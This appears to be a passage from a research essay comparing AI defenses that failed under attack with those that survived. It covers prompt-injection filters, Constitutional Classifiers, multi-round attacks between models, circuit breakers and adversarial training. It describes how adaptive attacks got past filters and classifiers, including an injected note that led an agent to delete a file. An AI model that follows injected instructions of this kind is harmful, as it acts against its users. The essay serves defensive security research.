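The share of submissions that worked is a poor measure of these defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The rate was probably higher with the filter because different people took part in the two challenges, or because some of them kept resubmitting a working prompt to make it shorter, not because the filter helped the attackers.

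### Filters that fell and classifiers that held

The four filters are classifiers, like Anthropic's safeguards, so using a classifier was not enough to survive adaptive attacks. The table compares them with the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic tested in its bounties.

| | Filters that fell | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | BERT-type models; Model Armor's is undisclosed | mostly Claude Haiku models, with a probe added in 2026 |
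| Training data | harmless prompts and known attacks | examples generated from written rules, including harmless near-misses |
| Text checked | outside text that reaches the agent | prompts and answers |
| Attacker's goal | one unauthorized action | detailed answers to most or all of a set of questions |
| Attacker's feedback | the agent's output, the filter's verdict and its confidence score | the system's replies |
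| Budget | up to 800 queries per scenario, plus the human contest | 198,000 to 695,000 queries in each of the later bounties |

BERT is an older family of small models that classify text. The version of PromptGuard in the human contest has 86 million parameters, almost certainly far fewer than any Claude Haiku model. A small classifier may miss an attack disguised in a complicated way that a larger one would detect.

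A filter trained on known attacks learns to recognize attacks like those, and an attacker can write one that looks different. Anthropic's classifiers are instead trained to recognize forbidden content, which an answer about chemical weapons has to contain in some form. Checking the answer therefore gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack after a disguised prompt has got through.

Prompt injections may also be harder to recognize. One prompt that beat the Protect AI filter was a polite note asking the assistant to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. This would be a normal request if it came from the user, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such notes without also raising many false alarms.

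These differences might explain why one group held up better, but the two sets of results can't prove it, because the attackers had different goals and the researchers counted success differently. In the human contest, a challenge counted as beaten once any participant succeeded. By that standard, all ten questions in Anthropic's prototype bounty would count as beaten, since at least four reports answered even the hardest one with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype did well because participants had to answer all ten with one strategy, whereas Nasr and colleagues did not require a single prompt to beat a filter in every scenario.

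Attackers also received different feedback. An attacker who sees a confidence score can tell whether a failed attempt came close, but participants in Anthropic's bounties saw only the system's replies. Government testers who could see the scores of Anthropic's classifiers found universal jailbreaks.

The difference in budget doesn't explain why the filters failed, because the search used at most 800 queries per scenario and usually far fewer. But we can learn little from that difference about how the classifiers would do against the same search with the same feedback. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, didn't test the classifiers that guard Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots.

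They also found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. They still consider filters worth using, because filters block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

### Eight defenses on small models

The Protect AI filter had already failed in an earlier study. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested it and seven other defenses against prompt injection, including a chatbot that looked for attacks, a filter for unnatural text, a warning to ignore outside commands, automatic rewording of outside text, and extra training. The adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defenses more than half the time.

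The study used 100 test cases and two agents, built on the small open models Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. In half the cases, the attacker tried to make the agent do direct harm, such as sending money, and in the other half, the attacker tried to steal private data. Without any defense, plain injected instructions worked 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Adaptive attacks worked more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on either agent, so the Llama agent with a defense was far more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than the undefended Llama agent was to plain ones.

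Part of that increase came from using a stronger kind of attack, which optimizes a string of text to add to the instruction. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of adapting to the defense by comparing strings optimized against an undefended agent with strings optimized against the defended one.

| Defense | Agent | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
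| Filter for unnatural text | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama | 8% | 54% |

The Protect AI filter caught 61% of the plain injections on both the Vicuna and Llama agents. It caught 1% of the adapted injections on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

These attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defense, which someone attacking a commercial service would not have. Nasr and colleagues later partly addressed this limitation with a search that did not need the weights of the models they attacked. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defense separately, so they can't say how well a combination would work.

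### One round and fifteen rounds

An attacker can learn a lot from replies alone. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack each other in 21 scenarios, such as getting a model to reveal a password or accept a forged review score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts, the replies and the scoring, while the defender started fresh each round.

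In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

More rounds give an attacker both more chances and more information. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with and without the attacker's memory. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests in up to 15 attempts, while those without it won none of 36. In these scenarios, the gain therefore came from learning rather than repetition.

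They also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, three times against each model. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two. This helps explain why a fixed list of attacks, most of them written for other models, gives such low success rates.

Even a simple defense, a paragraph instructing the defender to trust the original task over later additions, cut successful attacks in these scenarios from 110 to 70 out of 270. Successes fell from 13 to 0 out of 45 in the scenario with the forged review scores, but stayed at 18 in the one with a secret password. Letting defenders remember earlier rounds also helped, cutting the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% with the same attack instructions.

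The rise over 15 rounds is partly a result of the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed gradually, and their tasks may therefore reward persistence more than most real ones do. They also ran only five contests for each scenario and pair of models. The results are better evidence of the danger of stopping a test after one round than of how often these models would fail in practice.

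### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers were an early example of a training-based defense for language models that seemed stronger than it was. The method alters a model's internal representations of harmful content so that an answer breaks down if it starts to turn harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that this cut the success rate of an automated prompt attack from 88.7% to 11.2% on one model and from 44.5% to 2.5% on another. The paper also suggested using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker had triggered and then stopping the answer, an idea similar to the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system.

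The paper also claimed robustness to attackers who can change the numbers that represent words inside the model, rather than the words themselves. It reported that such attacks succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on the two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the attack and succeeded every time.

An attacker needs the model's weights for this, and Schwinn acknowledges that the threat model is unrealistically strong for proprietary models. But the developers' claim covered such attackers, so the result refutes that part of it.

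Nasr and colleagues' attack a year later is harder to dismiss, because it changed only the text. It succeeded on all the requests they tried from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. But they scored each attempt using the probabilities the model assigned to particular harmful words, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see. The result therefore refutes the broad claim of robustness to text attacks, but doesn't show how easily an ordinary user could repeat it.

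### Why adversarial training carried over poorly to text

Adversarial training depends on finding strong attacks with little computation. On CIFAR-10, PGD needs seven gradient steps per image. One of the best-known automated attacks on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token suffix. Running it on every training example would take far too much computation.

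More computation would only partly solve the problem, because even a small change in wording can alter a model's answer unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable for this reason and recommend methods that work with the text directly. Attacks on text also have no limit like ε, so the developer can't say which attacks the training has to cover.

Developers have therefore often trained on attacks collected in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the early failures of adversarial training on images, in which networks learned to resist weak or prepared attacks but failed against stronger ones. Unlike PGD, a fixed collection of attacks can't adapt to the model as it changes during training.

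Zhan and colleagues tested extra training that was further still from the original method. They removed the attacks that had succeeded from the training data and kept those the model had already resisted, along with its correct responses. In PGD training, the developer instead looks for the inputs on which the network does worst. The extra training cut the success rate of plain injections on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, but adaptive attacks still worked more than half the time.

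Data Sentinel came closer to the original method. Its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective like that of Mądry and colleagues, in which one side searches for injections that fool the detector and the other improves the detector against them. Nasr and colleagues still defeated it, using an attacking language model that they trained on the results of its own attempts. At first its prompts failed almost every time, but partway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. The successful prompt changed the model's task from judging a text's sentiment to deciding whether the text was spam, with sentiment only as a secondary clue. A min-max objective protects only against attacks that the search during training can find, and Data Sentinel's search had probably not covered attacks of this kind.

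## Which features set the surviving defenses apart?

Data Sentinel's developers trained it with the same kind of min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues used, and attackers still defeated it. A failed defense can share an important feature with a successful one. Four features might explain why adversarial training and classifier safeguards lasted: modest claims, compute-intensive training, open invitations to attack, and honest reports of the attacks that still worked. Each explanation is weaker if many failed defenses also had the feature, or if some defenses lasted without it.

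### Modest claims

A defense with a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack can lose at most 46 percentage points, so comparing defenses by points lost favors those with low claims. Dividing the surviving accuracy by the claimed accuracy removes this advantage. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 94% of its claimed accuracy, while PixelDefend, which had almost the same claim, kept 20%.

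Tramèr and colleagues broke other defenses whose claimed accuracy was low. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the developer trains a separate detector for each class to reject altered images. The claimed accuracy was 30% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8, and a better attack left 11%. EMPIR, a vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions, had a reported accuracy of 13.5%, and the new attack left 1.5%. But the EMPIR claim was more ambitious than its percentage suggests, because it allowed the attacker to make larger changes, with an ε of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than three times the limit Tramèr and colleagues used.

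Some high claims of accuracy under attack have held up. Mądry and colleagues claimed more than 89% for their digit network, which kept 98% of its reported accuracy through the white-box contest. The leading CIFAR-10 network in 2026 reaches 73.71%, far above any CIFAR-10 result that held up in 2018.

Cascade adversarial training made one of the lowest robustness claims because, according to Athalye and colleagues, its developers had correctly run a strong attack. A modest claim may therefore result from good testing. A strong attack brings measured accuracy close to the true accuracy under attack, which is low for most methods, so later attacks cannot reduce it much further.

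Athalye and colleagues recommend making specific, testable claims, and the claimed accuracy can be high. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy at an ε of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access, which is about twice the accuracy that adversarial training achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

The 2017 paper's language about guarantees and secure networks was more ambitious than its numbers. Nine years later, the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

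Anthropic's claims for its classifiers are limited in a different way, covering only universal jailbreaks. This makes the claims easier to uphold, but their usefulness depends on how much harm someone can do with a few answers.

### Costly training

Heavy computation is neither necessary for a defense to survive, as the one-step methods show, nor sufficient. The strongest thermometer-encoding network trained with seven attack steps per update, as many as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But its training used a custom attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network never learned to withstand a better one.

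ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image. When its developers added adversarial training, the combined defense was less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training failed to find strong adversarial examples because it did not account for the random choice of pixels.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, measured this effect for parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes at an ε of 4 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy, and one with noise in its weights kept 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 noise samples at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to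 44.50%. They tested five forms of the defense at two values of ε, and under this attack all ten networks did worse than the one without noise.

These cases suggest that the quality of the attack used in training matters more than the amount of computation. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that only adversarial training that optimizes its attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

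This explanation is easier to apply in hindsight. The developers of thermometer encoding presumably thought their training attack was strong, and its weakness became clear only when someone built a better attack. Unless researchers can judge an attack's strength in advance, "trained on a strong attack" comes close to meaning "not yet broken". Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment did provide some advance evidence that their attack was strong.

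The explanation also doesn't fit Anthropic's classifiers, whose training depended far more on written rules than on a search for attacks.

### Open invitations to attack

Many failed defenses were also open to inspection. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses in 2018, four of which had complete public code. They broke three of those four, but not adversarial training. Of the five without complete public code, they broke three completely and Defense-GAN partly, but not cascade adversarial training. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented had code that was public or available on request.

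Publishing code makes a weak defense easier to expose, though it doesn't make the defense stronger. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them. A defense without public code may therefore remain unbroken only because attacking it is too much work. Carlini and colleagues also want developers to release the trained network they tested in the paper. Otherwise, a later result may differ from the published one for reasons unrelated to the attack.

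Releasing a defense's code doesn't ensure that anyone will attack it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the papers cited in surveys of AI security and finds an average of about 42 on attacks and 29 on defenses. The two counts are compatible because many attack papers demonstrate a new kind of attack rather than retest a published defense. A contest can direct some of this effort at a particular defense. Mądry and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt the format of their MNIST contest, which ran until May 2022.

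Anthropic's bounties offered money but much less access, since participants could not inspect the classifiers. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrecy if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker can't learn about it by querying the system, as with an encryption key. A classifier's weights fit these conditions poorly, because retraining takes work and an attacker learns something about what the classifier permits from every prompt it blocks or allows. The bounties are therefore good evidence of how well the classifiers resist attackers with the same access, but weaker evidence of how well they resist attackers with more.

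An open contest from 2018 shows how much an attacker's access can matter. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, in which 352 people entered defenses, 96 entered one kind of attack and 63 entered another. The attacks could query each defense up to 1,000 times per image and received only its final answer. Under these conditions, the winning defenses did much better than the organizers' baseline networks, but only a small part of the improvement remained when the organizers gave attackers full access.

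Each day, contestants could also submit up to five new versions of a defense and see how each did against the five leading attacks. This let them adapt their defenses to those attacks, much as a company can repair a classifier between bounties.

### Reporting the attacks that worked

Honest reporting does not make a defense robust. Papers on failed defenses, including k-winners-take-all and the randomization layer, often reported successful attacks too. Those reports may have been accurate about the attacks they covered, but the defenses failed against attacks that had not been tried.

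Reporting that some attacks succeeded hardly distinguishes one image-classifier defense from another, because any drop in accuracy under attack shows that some attacks worked. The contrast is clearer for language models, where many developers of failed defenses claimed that almost no attacks succeeded.

Detailed reports help others find mistakes. The thermometer encoding paper included both figures that revealed the defense's gradient masking. Anthropic's reports of universal jailbreaks showed that its classifiers had slowed attackers but not stopped them all. Detailed reporting may therefore explain why the evidence on the surviving defenses is so good, rather than why they survived.

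A developer can use successful attacks to fix a defense without publishing anything. Publication helps mainly by letting outsiders check the fixes and build on the attacks.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases. "Costly" means training takes several times as much computation as usual. The last column gives the share of the claimed accuracy that survived, where the claimed and surviving figures are comparable.

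| Defense | Modest claim | Costly training | Attack search in training | Open to attack | Reported successful attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | yes | yes | yes | code, weights and contest | yes | kept 94% |
| PGD training, MNIST | no | yes | yes | code, weights and contest | yes | kept 98% |
| One-step training, random start | yes | no | yes, but can fail | weights | yes | close to PGD training |
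| Cascade adversarial training | yes | partly | partly | no complete code in 2018 | yes | kept 94% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | yes, limited to universal jailbreaks | unclear | little or none | bounties, closed weights | yes | testers found universal jailbreaks, usually after many hours |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | yes | yes | yes, but masked | code available | yes | kept 0.3% |
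| Asymmetrical adversarial training | yes | yes | yes | code available | yes | kept 37% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | no | yes | yes, but weak | no complete code in 2018 | yes | kept 38% |
| Randomization layer | yes | no | no | code | yes | kept 0% |
| Data Sentinel | no | unclear | yes | unclear | almost none | attackers bypassed it |

Modest claims, compute-heavy training and open code do not consistently separate the defenses that survived from those that failed, and reporting successful attacks was nearly universal among image defenses. The k-winners-take-all network had all four features, at least in a weak form, but lost nearly all its claimed accuracy. Cascade adversarial training held up under attack even though it had no complete public code.

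Some of the entries are debatable. A claim of 50% on CIFAR-10 was modest compared with the 80% for thermometer encoding, but higher than the 46% of Mądry and colleagues. Released code is a much weaker invitation than a contest. If only a contest or bounty counts as an open invitation, both main families had one and the failed defenses in the table did not. But both families also attracted unusual attention, so the invitation may have improved their records without making the defenses stronger.

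### Rival explanations

Adversarial training has a precise threat model, but so did most of the rival defenses that failed, so precision probably doesn't explain its survival. Precision mainly makes a claim easier to refute. A narrow threat model does leave a developer with less to defend. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial training is meant for one specific kind of change, and they advise testing images with rotations, blur or random noise only when a developer claims general robustness. Adversarial training avoids those tests because it makes no such claim.

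The evidence that simplicity matters is mixed. Many of the failed image defenses had extra components, and a PGD-trained network has none. But asymmetrical adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as very simple and unlikely to mask gradients, was also broken. Its developers had designed a reasonable adaptive attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the network picks, and targeting one class at a time worked much better. Anthropic's safeguards are also evidence against the simplicity explanation, because they add new models to the system.

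Resources alone don't explain why some defenses survived, though money and staff probably help a company run a safeguard for years. Anthropic could pay for bounties, retrain its classifiers and give government experts early access. But adaptive attacks broke Google's Model Armor, and Google's flagship model did poorly in the FAR.AI test. The 2017 paper had five authors, and the contests needed little more than two trained networks and a way to check entries.

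Limited access may explain part of the classifier safeguards' record, since bounty participants saw much less than the government testers did. It doesn't explain the record of adversarial training, because anyone has been able to download the contest networks and compute their gradients since late 2017. Incentives are harder to compare. The image contests offered a place on a leaderboard, the bounties offered thousands of dollars, and a real attacker might want the forbidden answers far more than either.

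The safeguards also differ in that their developers repaired them between tests. Mądry and colleagues left their networks unchanged, so every later attack added to the same record. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers several times, so each version has its own, shorter record. Athalye and colleagues advise that when a developer changes a defense after an evaluation, the next adaptive attack should use knowledge of the new version. By that rule, years of attacks on older classifiers provide little evidence about the latest one's robustness, although its developers may have learned a good deal from them.

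The best rival explanation for why adversarial training survived, that it includes a strong attack in the training loop, therefore fits the classifiers badly. Limited access and repairs could explain why the classifiers survived, but not why adversarial training did. The two families may have lasted for different reasons.

### What researchers advise

Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in 2019 as a checklist for developers and reviewers. Its main items are a precise threat model, attacks adapted to the defense, released code and models, accuracy on ordinary inputs, and basic checks that the attacks work. One such check is that doubling the number of attack steps should not produce more successes. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it.

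The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items neither necessary nor sufficient, and say that some of the strongest defenses, such as adversarial training, do not meet all of them. For example, the evaluation in the 2017 paper did not include a gradient-free attack, which the list recommends.

Other developers used checklists more rigidly. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that treated the five warning signs of gradient masking as a pass-or-fail test, even though Athalye and colleagues had said the list might be incomplete. Parametric noise injection showed none of the five signs, yet its apparent gains came from masking. Popovic and colleagues suggest extending the test with attacks that average over a defense's randomness, but admit that the longer test could also miss cases.

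Tramèr and colleagues urge developers to concentrate on adaptive attacks, move the results of other attacks to an appendix, and keep each attack as simple as possible. They also stress that they needed no new technical tools to break the thirteen defenses. One developer team had tried three adaptive attacks on its speech-recognition defense. One of these was close to the attack that finally worked, but it failed partly because of a small error in how it handled the first part of the recording. A developer can therefore have the right idea for an attack and still wrongly conclude that the defense works.

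For language models, Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defenses by hand, then make it easy for others to try. They warn against treating today's automated attacks as a target to beat, because a defense can resist those and still fail against a person. They also want companies to give human testers the details of the defense being attacked. Anthropic's bounties followed this advice in part, by explaining the design.

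These recommendations overlap partly because the same people wrote them. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four main papers, from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025, and Aleksander Mądry co-wrote two. Their advice is based on many successful attacks, but the four papers are not independent opinions.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* points out that a researcher can often publish an attack after finding one new failure, while someone proposing a defense has to show that it withstands adaptive attacks, which is much harder. If researchers respond to these incentives, stricter testing may produce fewer but better defenses.

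### How common is good practice?

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to count evaluation practices across a large number of defenses. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears. Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples and jailbreaks, but developers face many of the same choices about testing.

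About 80% of the papers released code, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Yet the introduction to the paper reporting these figures says developers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defense. The difference may depend on what counts as considering such an attacker, so the 58% could include some weak tests. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nearly all the defenses in their study had adaptive evaluations, which was probably generous, since their own summaries describe three of the thirteen as having none.

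Only about 48% of the backdoor papers at AI conferences, and 39% at security conferences, reported accuracy on ordinary inputs. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much a defense lowers that accuracy. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues then retested some of the defenses with five existing attacks. On ImageNet, only one defense both stopped nearly all the attacks and kept the model's accuracy high. But the attacks were not adapted to each defense. The study measured how common good practices were and did not check whether defenses with released code or adaptive tests lasted longer than the others.

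### Two families and too many possible causes

We can't tell from only two families of surviving defenses which of at least four features made the difference. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and adding the six rival explanations (including a strong attack in training) raises the number of combinations to 1,024. Counting each network separately doesn't help much, because the top networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard all use adversarial training and share most of its features.

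The cases aren't a random sample either. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and the four proposed explanations come from looking at defenses already known to have lasted. The nine defenses from the 2018 conference are closer to a fair sample, because Athalye and colleagues included every defense there that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Two kept nearly all their claimed accuracy, and both relied mainly on adversarial training. If every pair of the nine had been equally likely to survive, the chance of getting that pair would have been 1 in 36.

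This is suggestive, but the defenses were grouped after the results were known. The same two defenses also made modest claims, underwent strong tests and had no component that obscured their gradients, so the nine cases can't show which features explain their survival.

Controlled experiments can provide much stronger evidence for a single cause than any comparison between published defenses. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and with PGD, only the PGD-trained version had any resistance to PGD. The network and data were the same, so the training attack must have caused the difference. This evidence applies only to image classifiers.

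No comparable experiment separates the possible reasons the classifier safeguards survived. Someone would have to give similar attackers different levels of access to the same unchanged system, then repeat the test after repairs. A company could do this with its own safeguards, but outside researchers would need the company's help.
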